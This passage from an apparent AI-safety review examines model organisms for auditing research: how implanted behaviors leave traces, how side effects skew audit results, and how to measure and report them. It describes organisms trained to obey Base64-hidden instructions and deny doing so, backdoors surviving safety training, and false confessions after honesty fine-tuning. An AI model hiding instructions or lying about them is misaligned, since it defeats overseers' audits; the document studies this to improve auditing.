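To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an auditing agent, which had to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For an organism with false beliefs, naming the general topic was enough for a 2, while higher grades required specific facts.

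| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent did far better with the activation differences, even when it couldn't question the organism. It was much better at finding the topic than the details, which makes sense if the differences mostly reflect the training data's topic.

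Minder and colleagues tested whether the traces come from overfitting. They ran an organism while replacing the part of its activations that lies along the direction d with the base model's. If P is the projection onto d, the new activations are

P h_base + (I − P) h_organism.

Replacing activations along the trace's direction made all three tested models worse at predicting their own training documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, and the third changed about as much as it did when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions. In at least two of the models, then, the trace was a side effect that improved predictions of the training data but worsened predictions of ordinary text.

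The tool did find the right topic in these organisms, but it might not work on a model that acquired the same behavior in another way. Training on a moderately narrow domain left weaker traces than the implants did, and broad chat training left few or no detectable ones. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the organisms with the model as it was before chat training. The implant's traces therefore stood out from all the changes that chat training had made, which suggests that they are much stronger than one would expect from a behavior learned during ordinary development.

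### Equal behavior, unequal results

If a tool responds partly to how researchers trained an organism, its success should vary between organisms that show the same behavior equally often. Szablewski and colleagues tested this directly. The October 2026 version of their paper covers 61 organisms made from two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, using seven training techniques. The organisms have false beliefs about baking cakes, favor Italian food or bring up submarines.

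Six of the techniques train a finished chat model, using DPO, transcripts or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats a stage of the model's original chat training, with the behavior added to a small part of the data.

The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the organisms with each behavior had similar activation rates. Nearly all the rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers then tried to identify the behaviors with several interpretability tools. The table shows logit lens results for the activation differences of five submarine organisms. The last two columns give the total probability of submarine-related tokens among the lens's top 100.

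| Training | Activation rate | Last layer | One layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

In the last layer, the highest probability is about 20 times the lowest, although the organism with the lowest probability has the highest activation rate. One layer earlier, the organism that was easiest to read is the hardest. Someone who tested the logit lens on one organism at one layer could conclude that it works very well or hardly at all.

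The differences also depended on access to the base model. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the lens to the organisms' last layer without comparing them to the base model, submarine-related tokens never exceeded about 0.001% probability. An outside auditor of a commercial model often has no earlier version to compare it with.

No training technique consistently produced the organisms that were easiest or hardest to read across behaviors, tools and base models. Integrated DPO came closest, with the lowest or second-lowest score for every behavior on steering and on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behavior clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Submarine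 organisms trained on synthetic examples were generally harder to read than those trained on existing ones.

Chance variation between training runs doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers retrained the cake organisms with the data in two other orders and got similar results. But the tools rarely identified the cake behavior in any version, which left little room for the results to vary.

They also made 96 distilled organisms, each by training a clean model on transcripts from a teacher model that showed the behavior. Most of the teachers were organisms from the suite, and the rest were ordinary models instructed to show the behavior. Activation oracles identified the behavior in 16.3% of attempts on models distilled from the suite's organisms, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained organisms. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher had learned the behavior through DPO.

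Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns the behavior from otherwise normal answers, so it doesn't pick up the unnatural style of the data used to implant the behavior in the teacher. This fits the results, because the students and some of the most readable organisms were all trained on transcripts with SFT, so the training objective alone can't explain why they differ in readability.

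Organisms with equal activation rates can still behave differently, because one that mentions a submarine once in a long answer counts the same as one that writes about nothing else. The researchers checked whether an investigator could guess the behavior from ordinary answers, and excluded the submarine organisms trained on documents because the investigator often could. Smaller differences may remain. The experiments also used harmless behaviors in models with about a billion parameters, so the size of the variation may not carry over to larger models.

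Misfires are unlikely to explain the results, because the organisms rarely misfired. These experiments don't show whether other side effects, such as lost abilities, contributed.

### Does damage hide a behavior?

Wang and colleagues looked for such a connection in 19 organisms from the same suite. They measured how well each organism kept its general abilities and how well the logit lens revealed its behavior, then calculated rank correlations between these measures. A rank correlation of 1 means the organisms rank in the same order on both measures, and −1 means the opposite order. The lens worked better on organisms with more general knowledge (0.76), better chat quality (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58).

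We would expect this correlation if damage hid the behavior. But with 19 organisms, even a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The training method could also affect both measures, since organisms trained with DPO kept more of their abilities, and DPO might make a behavior easier to read for reasons other than reduced damage.

One of the Pando car-purchase organisms was trained to answer only yes or no, and as a side effect it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. A version retrained with DPO could still explain its decisions. An auditor who relies on explanations will therefore do worse on the original organism, even though both follow the same rule.

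Wang and colleagues used 80 such pairs for a better-controlled comparison, since the difficulty of the rule can't explain a difference between two organisms that share it. They ran nine methods of recovering the rule on both versions of each organism, then tested whether the methods improved most where retraining had restored the most ability. For the logit lens, changes in the measures of damage accounted for 25% of the variation in improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. One other method showed a relationship, but it depended heavily on a single organism. The remaining seven methods showed no clear relationship.

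The original 80 organisms also show that a simple correlation can be misleading. Almost every auditing method worked better on organisms with better general abilities. This was true even of an agent that couldn't have benefited from an organism's chat quality, because it saw only ten of the organism's yes-or-no answers and never interacted with it.

The difficulty of the rules explained the correlations between the organisms' ability and successful audits. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage. Some rules look complicated but depend on a single fact, such as whether the car is used, because their other branches all lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore measured simplicity by how accurately the best rule based on one fact could reproduce the organism's decisions. Once they adjusted for this, the correlations fell to near zero.

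The researchers applied the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that first corrects for how later layers would change the activations, to the 163 clinical organisms whose behavior met the thresholds. The direction of the correlation between an organism's remaining abilities and the share of tokens from the lens that were relevant to its bias depended on the bias, as the table shows.

| Bias | Organisms | General knowledge | Chat quality | Medical accuracy |
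|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | 59 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Age | 43 | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

The lens revealed more about the race bias in organisms with better abilities, but less about the age bias. For the gender bias, the only clear relationship was with chat quality, and the lens revealed less in organisms with better chat quality. The three results together don't support a general rule that damage hides a behavior or that it exposes one.

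One possible reason is that the organisms reveal some biases more openly than others in their reasoning. Among answers that matched the bias, the race organisms cited the patient's race in 79% of cases, while the age organisms cited age in 9%. A more capable model might state a bias more clearly when it mentions the bias, and find better medical reasons for the same answer when it doesn't. This is a guess that Wang and colleagues didn't test.

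An agent also audited each organism, with and without interpretability tools. Of the 60 correlations between measures of damage and the agent's scores, only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It was negative, so gender organisms with better chat quality were harder to audit. Damage may therefore change what a tool shows without much affecting whether the auditor succeeds.

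The researchers acknowledge that all of these results are correlations. The organisms also aren't fully independent, because 58 of the 163 are trained organisms merged partway back towards the base model. A more direct experiment would damage copies of one organism to different degrees while keeping its activation rate constant, then audit each copy.

A tool can also create a false lead. In one audit of an organism with the age bias, steering intended to make the model more honest led it to name lithium, a drug that wasn't in the patient's case. The auditing agent decided that the organism had a hidden habit of prescribing lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age. The agent's score fell from 3.11 without steering to 1.00, the lowest possible score, with steering.

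### Audits that erase the behavior

In some auditing methods, the auditor fine-tunes a suspect model to be more honest, then asks it what it is hiding. In 2026, researchers in SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research, found that this training can erase the behavior the auditor is looking for.

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was trained to follow instructions hidden in a user's prompt and to deny doing so when asked. The instructions, such as one to write in Polish, were encoded in Base64, which makes text look like random characters. Across 176 test prompts, the model followed the hidden instruction in 81.3% and admitted to having one in only 0.6%.

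The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 770 conversations about unrelated exam questions. In half of them, the assistant answers wrongly and then admits the mistake. In the other half, it answers correctly and denies having made a mistake.

After honesty training, the model's confession rate rose to 58.5%, but the model had largely stopped following the hidden instruction, doing so in only 8.0% of cases. It confessed 103 times and had followed the instruction in only 14 conversations, so at least 86% of the confessions were false. It also confessed on 27.7% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

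Ordinary fine-tuning had much the same effect on the behavior. Fine-tuning on 500 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, cut the rate at which the model followed hidden instructions from 81.8% to about 8%, so the loss didn't depend on the honesty data. A simpler organism, trained never to use the word "smile", used it in 175 of 200 test answers after fine-tuning on 4,000 Alpaca examples.

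A commenter on these results objected that the choice of data might exaggerate the problem. Alpaca's answers differ in style from those of a chat-trained model, so the model's weights may have to change a lot to imitate them. Fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers might do less damage. The commenter was discussing a different organism, which had an implanted belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. Alpaca training had reduced its expression of that belief from 77% to 29%.

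The researchers didn't report the suggested test. The objection seems weaker for the Base64 organism, which would have had less need to adapt to the style because about 90% of the data used to create it was already from Alpaca.

The same commenter suggested that new, very specific knowledge is easy to lose because it isn't useful in later training. That could make implanted behaviors more fragile than ones a model acquires over a long development process. But the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, so not all implanted behaviors are fragile.

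These results also cast doubt on earlier tests of honesty training that used the same kind of organism without reporting whether it still followed hidden instructions. Some of the confessions those tests counted as successes may have been false. Another commenter had found that even the unmodified Llama 70B model falsely confesses to hidden goals, so confessions need to be compared with the base model's answers as well as with the organism's behavior.

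### Must model organisms be natural?

Arcadia Alignment concludes from its tests that researchers should build more natural model organisms. It argues that a model with a harmful trait is much less useful for research if it otherwise no longer behaves like a normal AI. It also wants the trait to develop more naturally. It compares an organism trained to imitate bad behavior to a person forced to profess a religion, who probably differs in many ways from a sincere believer. It therefore proposes shaping a model's motivations and letting the behavior follow from them.

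*on model organisms 1*, posted in June 2026 by a member of the same team, argues that much of the confusion comes from the name "model organism". Biologists chose the mouse because it is convenient and well studied, and because it shares ancestors with the species they want to learn about. The essay proposes reserving the term for AI models, such as Google's Gemma models, that come from training processes companies use or might use.

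One proposal is to call a model a "knockout" or "ablation" if researchers deliberately changed its training to see what happens. Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930, is an example. Models with a deliberately implanted behavior, including those in *AuditBench* and *Sleeper Agents*, would be called "trait models" or "pathology models".

The distinction helps explain why side effects matter more in some studies than in others. To make a knockout, researchers change the training and look for the consequences, so an unexpected one, such as emergent misalignment, is a finding. When researchers build a trait model, they start with the behavior they want, so any other change interferes with the study.

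Models with naturally occurring behaviors can't simply replace those with implanted ones. Researchers can grade auditors on an implanted behavior because they know what they implanted, but they may not agree on the right answer for a natural one. Some of the behaviors they fear may not yet occur naturally in any model. Even integrated DPO, the more realistic method from Szablewski and colleagues, changes only one stage of training and adds a behavior that researchers invented.

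*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much interpretability tools help an agent make predictions about a model. It warns that a benefit found by testing only on implanted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones.

In *Three types of model organism*, Ward suggests making artificial organisms more informative by building the same kind of model with several independent methods and seeing which results agree. The variation that Szablewski and colleagues found is a strong argument for this. But agreement would still be weak evidence if all the methods had the same side effect. For example, organisms trained on different synthetic documents might all leak their training documents.

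### What a damaged organism can still show

A critic of Arcadia Alignment's conclusions argued that how much damage to a model organism matters depends on what the organism is used for. The critic thought the damage mattered little for work on extreme personas or emergent misalignment, but did matter for difficult auditing tests.

A damaged model organism can still show that something is possible. For example, one organism whose backdoor survives a certain kind of safety training is enough to show that a backdoor can survive it. The organism's poor grammar or narrow vocabulary wouldn't undermine that result unless the damage itself helped the backdoor survive. But researchers could infer little from the result about how often backdoors survive in undamaged models.

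Side effects are more likely to undermine claims about how well an auditing method works. Suppose a tool identifies the behavior in 90% of organisms, all of which leak their training documents. That result is weak evidence that the tool would work on a deceptive model that doesn't leak. The independent researchers who found leaks in many public organisms also warned that a future deceptive model probably wouldn't have them, so the tools could look better than they are.

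A failed audit can be informative if the side effects should have made the behavior easier to find. If a tool can't identify a behavior in an organism that repeats descriptions of it, there is little reason to expect the tool to work on a model that doesn't. A failure on the Pando organism that couldn't explain its decisions is less informative, because the damage may have caused the failure. Researchers therefore need to know whether a side effect makes a behavior easier or harder to find, and the clinical organisms show that this can vary from one behavior to another.

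Side effects can bias a comparison of two auditing tools even when both are tested on the same organism. If one tool analyzes activation differences and the other relies on questioning the model, strong traces of the training in the activations help the first, while poor chat quality hurts the second. The ranking could reverse on an organism with the same behavior but weaker side effects.

Studies of how training changes a model can still be valid despite side effects if they include a matched control. If a model trained on bad medical advice and a control trained on good advice lose the same amount of chat quality, that loss doesn't explain why only the first becomes malicious. Tests of fine-tuning methods for extracting a hidden behavior mainly require that the behavior survive the fine-tuning. If training on 500 ordinary examples could erase the behavior, the organism would be useless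 for this test even if it were otherwise undamaged.

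## How to measure and report side effects

Builders of model organisms nearly always report how often the target behavior appears, but few report what else the training changed. Wang and colleagues checked 11 earlier works for five kinds of measurement.

| Measurement | Fully reported | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 4 | 0 | 7 |
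| Chat quality | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Naturalness of activations | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Three of the works reported only the target behavior. Wang and colleagues chose both the works and the categories, so the counts are a rough guide to the field.

The survey has no columns for refusals or misfires. Without a misfire column, a work that tested only triggered inputs gets the same mark for the target behavior as *Sleeper Agents*, which tested inputs with and without the trigger. *AuditBench* also gets no credit for the checks in its appendix, where Sheshadri and colleagues tested instruction following and compared the organisms with the base model. Wang and colleagues may have read a version without that appendix.

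### Five measures and their scales

Wang and colleagues recommend measuring all five and put four of them on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the base model.

| Measure | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | Rate with the trigger and with the trigger removed | Not scaled; must meet set thresholds |
| General knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU | Organism's accuracy / base model's, at most 1 |
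| Chat quality | Judge's ratings on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions | Organism's rating / base model's, at most 1 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | Judge guesses which model wrote a math solution, with accuracy d | 2(1 − d), at most 1 |
| Naturalness of activations | Share r of words decoded from activation differences that relate to the behavior | 1 − r |

For an organism with a special subject, such as medicine, they add accuracy in that subject.

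The scaled scores can mislead because their maximum of 1 hides improvements, which are also off-target effects. They also stay above zero when an organism can get answers right by guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so an organism that guesses at random gets about 25% right. If the base model gets 68% right, the organism's scaled score is still 0.37.

Chance alone pulls the reasoning score below 1. The judge classifies solutions to 100 questions. If it can't distinguish the two models, its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The score is capped at 1 and falls only when accuracy exceeds 50%, so an organism identical to its base model would average about 0.96. The clinical organisms trained with DPO averaged between 0.95 and 0.97, so their reasoning may not have changed.

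Wang and colleagues also average the scores into a single number. Their SFT organisms with the age bias scored 0.92 on this average, although they had lost a quarter of the base model's medical accuracy. It is safer to report each score separately, along with the raw results for both models.

### A reporting procedure

The five measures leave out refusals and any change that nobody thought to test for. The seven-step procedure in this table covers both. Researchers have taken most of the steps individually, but no one seems to have applied all seven to a published organism.

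| Step | Current status |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended scope of the behavior before testing | Proposal, though a few researchers have preregistered criteria |
| 2. Test triggered, near-miss and ordinary inputs | Triggered inputs are established practice; untriggered ones are common for backdoors; near-misses are less common |
| 3. Run the same tests on the base model and a matched control | Base model is common; matched control is less common |
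| 4. Measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests, with and without the trigger | Proposal; researchers usually measure only part of this |
| 5. Search for unexpected changes | Recent practice in a few works |
| 6. Resample whatever the search finds | Recent practice, as in *AuditBench* |
| 7. Report all results, including failures, with their denominators | Uneven |

The first step matters because, once the tests are done, any surprise can look like part of the behavior. For the hypothetical organism that praises teachers, the builder would have to decide whether a retired teacher counts and whether the model should also praise lesson plans. The builder should also list which other scores they expect to change. The dispute over Arcadia Alignment's results was partly about whether a poetic model ought to get worse at following precise instructions, and a prediction made before the tests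 would have helped settle it.

New test inputs should differ from the training data in more than wording. Lamerton and Roger reserved some user characteristics, writing styles and patterns of escalation for their tests. Ordinary inputs should also vary, because a side effect can appear only on inputs that trigger it. For example, a model that has become cold towards upset users will look normal on coding questions.

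Step 4 produces 12 refusal rates, four each for the organism, the base model and the control.

### Subtracting the control's change

To isolate the effect of the implant on any score, researchers can subtract the matched control's change from the organism's:

effect of the implant = (organism − base model) − (control − base model).

Suppose researchers give 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests to each model, and the base model refuses 6%, the control 14% and the organism 19%. The organism's refusal rate rose by 13 points and the control's by 8, so the implant accounts for the 5-point difference.

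The base model's rate cancels out of the formula, which leaves the organism's rate minus the control's. The base rate is still worth measuring because it shows that ordinary training added 8 points, and that anyone who uses the organism gets a total change of 13 points from the base model.

The implant's estimated 5-point effect is much less certain than the organism's 13-point change from the base model. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 19 points for the total change and −2 to 12 for the implant's effect, so the implant may have had no effect on refusals. With 1,000 requests per model and the same rates, the interval for the implant's effect would be about 2 to 8 points. Giving every model the same requests and comparing the answers request by request usually narrows it further.

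Testing the models on more requests doesn't correct for chance differences between training runs. If researchers retrained the control with a new random seed, it might refuse 10% or 18% of the requests, and the apparent effect of the implant would change. Schreiber and Goldstein's work on emergent misalignment shows that results can vary between seeds. Researchers should train both models several times and report the results of each run. Wang and colleagues used three seeds for every configuration.

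For a conditional organism, researchers need to do the subtraction separately for triggered and untriggered inputs. If the implant adds 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on both, the side effect doesn't depend on the trigger.

### Searching for changes that nobody predicted

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find differences between models using only their answers. They gave 1,000 real user prompts to a model organism and its base model. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. A language model then summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "the organism gives shorter answers".

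A judge tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts by deciding which model showed the behavior more, if either did. The frequency f of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge saw a difference. Its accuracy a is the share of those differences that were in the predicted direction. Together they give the net difference between the models:

net difference = f(2a − 1).

One of the organisms was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female. The search missed this behavior but found that the organism gave shorter, less detailed answers, sometimes repeated itself, and made more factual errors. The hypothesis about factual errors had a frequency of 26.5% and an accuracy of 72%, for a net difference of about 12 percentage points.

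The other organism was a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The search found its harmful advice, which appeared on only 3.4% of prompts, and also found that its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. A drop in length this large could affect almost any other test, including ratings of chat quality.

The method is therefore promising for finding side effects, but it detects only changes that appear in answers to the chosen prompts. Few of the ordinary prompts could elicit the Gemma organism's assumption about the user. A search for conditional side effects would also need triggered and near-miss prompts. Kempf and colleagues also note that their evaluation can't show how many real differences the search missed. Adding a matched control to the search would show which differences come from the implant.

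Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities or internal features can also compare these between models. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next tokens, which can reveal a change even on text unrelated to it. Kempf and colleagues tried a different comparison of token probabilities, which mostly found changes in formatting. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for internal features that only one of two models has, and recommends this as a first step for finding unknown behaviors, followed by rigorous validation.

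Researchers need to validate odd answers because a search through thousands of answers will always turn up some. They can sample all three models again on the prompt that produced the odd answer and on similar new prompts. They should estimate the rate from the new samples only, because they picked out the original answer for being odd. For a side effect that appears in 0.5% of answers, they need about 600 new samples for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

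### What a clean result rules out

If a model misfires at rate m, the chance of seeing no misfires in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is approximately

m = 3/n.

If there are no misfires in 200 trials, the true misfire rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or about 0.3% if there are none in 1,000 trials. Lamerton and Roger report a slightly higher limit of 1.9% for one of their organisms with no misfires in 200 conversations, because they used a two-sided interval.

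Both limits assume independent trials. Suppose a builder samples 10 answers to each of 20 prompts, and each prompt either always causes a misfire or never does. The 200 answers then contain no more information than 20 would, and if there are no misfires, the upper limit on the misfire rate is 14%. The builder should report the number of prompts as well as the number of answers, and using 200 different prompts would be better.

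Reports should also state how many results are missing from each denominator. Lamerton and Roger's judge model sometimes refused to score a reply because of its content. After retries, 271 of 34,447 judgments (under 1%) were still missing, affecting 169 of 3,500 conversations. Of the missing judgments, 83% were for conversations that contained the trigger. Lamerton and Roger calculate that, in the worst case, the true activation rates could be about 3.5 points higher than reported.

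A report should also cover the organisms that a builder discards. If they train 20 organisms and release the 5 that behave well, readers need the results for all 20 to know how often the method causes damage.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Most of these tests rely on a language model to decide whether a behavior appears in an answer. Lamerton and Roger's judge flagged 19 of 100 conversations in which the organism trained without negative examples seemed to favor a different politician. They checked 10 flagged conversations of this kind by hand, drawn from several organisms, and agreed with the judge on 7. The judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, was therefore 70%, and the corrected count is

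19 × 0.7 ≈ 13.

With only 10 conversations checked, the true precision could be from about 40% to 89%, which gives between 8 and 17 real cases. The judge may also have missed some. Lamerton and Roger found no missed cases among 20 unflagged conversations from all their test sets, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be up to 14%. If that rate applied to the 81 unflagged conversations here, there would be about 11 more real cases. Thirteen is a reasonable best estimate, but checking more conversations by hand could change it considerably.

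Precision also changes with how common the behavior is. A judge that makes the same mistakes on ordinary answers will have lower precision in a test with fewer real cases, so builders can't reuse the 70% for another organism. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead use the judge's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. If the judge flags a share p of the answers, the corrected rate is

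(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 3% of answers from a model that never misfires. If it flags 3% of an organism's answers, the corrected misfire rate is therefore zero. If it flags 5%, the corrected rate is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%.

The correction needs answers labeled by people, and many of them if the behavior is rare. If specificity is 97% in a sample of 100 labeled answers, the true value could be between about 92% and 99%, a range wider than the misfire rate in the example. When few answers are flagged, checking all of them by hand is simpler and more reliable. In a test with 1,000 answers, a 5% flag rate means reading 50. The builder still needs to check a sample of unflagged answers for missed cases.

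A judge can also make different mistakes on different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured this with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When one judge graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for a Qwen model and 0.09 for a Gemma model. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models reversed the result, making the better model appear worse with high confidence.

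This could easily happen when researchers compare an organism with its control. An organism trained to be enthusiastic might write many friendly answers that a judge mistakes for lavish praise. The organism would then seem to misfire more than its control, even if both misfired equally often. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model, which here means labeling some answers from both the organism and its control. If J is low, Fiedler recommends treating all the results with caution.

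### Testing many behaviors at once

Builders who test many behaviors need a compact way to present the results, such as the cross-effect matrix in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). Each row is a behavior the researchers tried to change, and each column is a behavior they measured. Entries where the row and column are the same behavior show intended effects, and the other entries show side effects.

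They changed behaviors by steering the models' activations. For each behavior, they steered three models at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge scored every answer on 67 behaviors. The entry for row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = average over prompts of the slope of behavior j's score against the strength of steering for behavior i.

Between 33% and 50% of the entries tested showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions, which served much the same purpose as a matched control, changed scores by only about 0.007, so the effects are unlikely to have come from disturbing the activations in general.

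The effect of steering towards one behavior on another often differed from the reverse effect. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made its answers less thorough. Builders therefore can't infer how implanting behavior B affects behavior A from how implanting A affects B.

Steering is a different intervention from training, so these percentages don't measure how common side effects are in model organisms. The table format is easy to reuse, however, and Hunter and colleagues' spillover scores for 24 traits are already such a matrix. We propose two adaptations for model organisms. Each entry could be the organism's score minus its matched control's. With a LoRA adapter, a builder could also vary q, the factor that scales the adapter's change, in the same way as steering strength. A side effect that grows steadily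 with q is more convincing than a single difference between two models.

A large matrix produces false alarms. For one of the models, Ong and colleagues tested 52 steered behaviors against 66 others, which makes 3,432 entries. If steering had no side effects at all, about 172 of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values of all N tests from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

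0.05k/N,

and accepts the first k results. On average, this keeps the share of false alarms among the accepted results to about 5% or less. In this model, 1,124 entries passed, so one would expect at most about 56 of them to be false.

With this correction, testing more behaviors makes it harder for any one side effect to reach significance, so a builder could make an organism look undamaged by adding irrelevant tests. If only one of the 3,432 side effects were real, it would need a p-value below about 0.000015 to be significant. Builders should therefore publish every estimate with its confidence interval, along with the smallest effect their test could reliably detect. In Ong and colleagues' study, this was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so there could be smaller side effects even where the study found no significant ones.

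Counting significant entries can also overstate an implant's side effects. A single pattern, roughly how elaborate or terse the answers are, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. If an implant makes answers more elaborate, that one change could be counted as a side effect in many columns.

### Optimizing for the reported scores

One objection to standard measures is that builders will optimize for them, a concern both Arcadia Alignment and Wang and colleagues raise about their own tests. For example, a builder could add the base model's math solutions to the training data. This would probably raise the natural reasoning score, which is based on math problems, but the organism might still reason strangely about medicine.

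Scores can also mislead without any such attempt. Suppose a builder trains 100 organisms that all misfire on 3% of untriggered inputs, and tests each one on 50 inputs. About 22 will show no misfires. If the builder releases one of these and reports a misfire rate of zero, the report understates the true rate of 3%, even though the builder ran the test honestly.

Testing the chosen organism on new inputs corrects for this kind of luck. To discourage deliberate optimization, builders can hold back some kinds of tests until they have chosen the final organism, or ask someone else to run the open-ended search. Neither precaution works for long with a public test set, since later builders can train with it in mind. The objection is still a weak reason to omit the scores, because without them readers would know even less about what the training changed.
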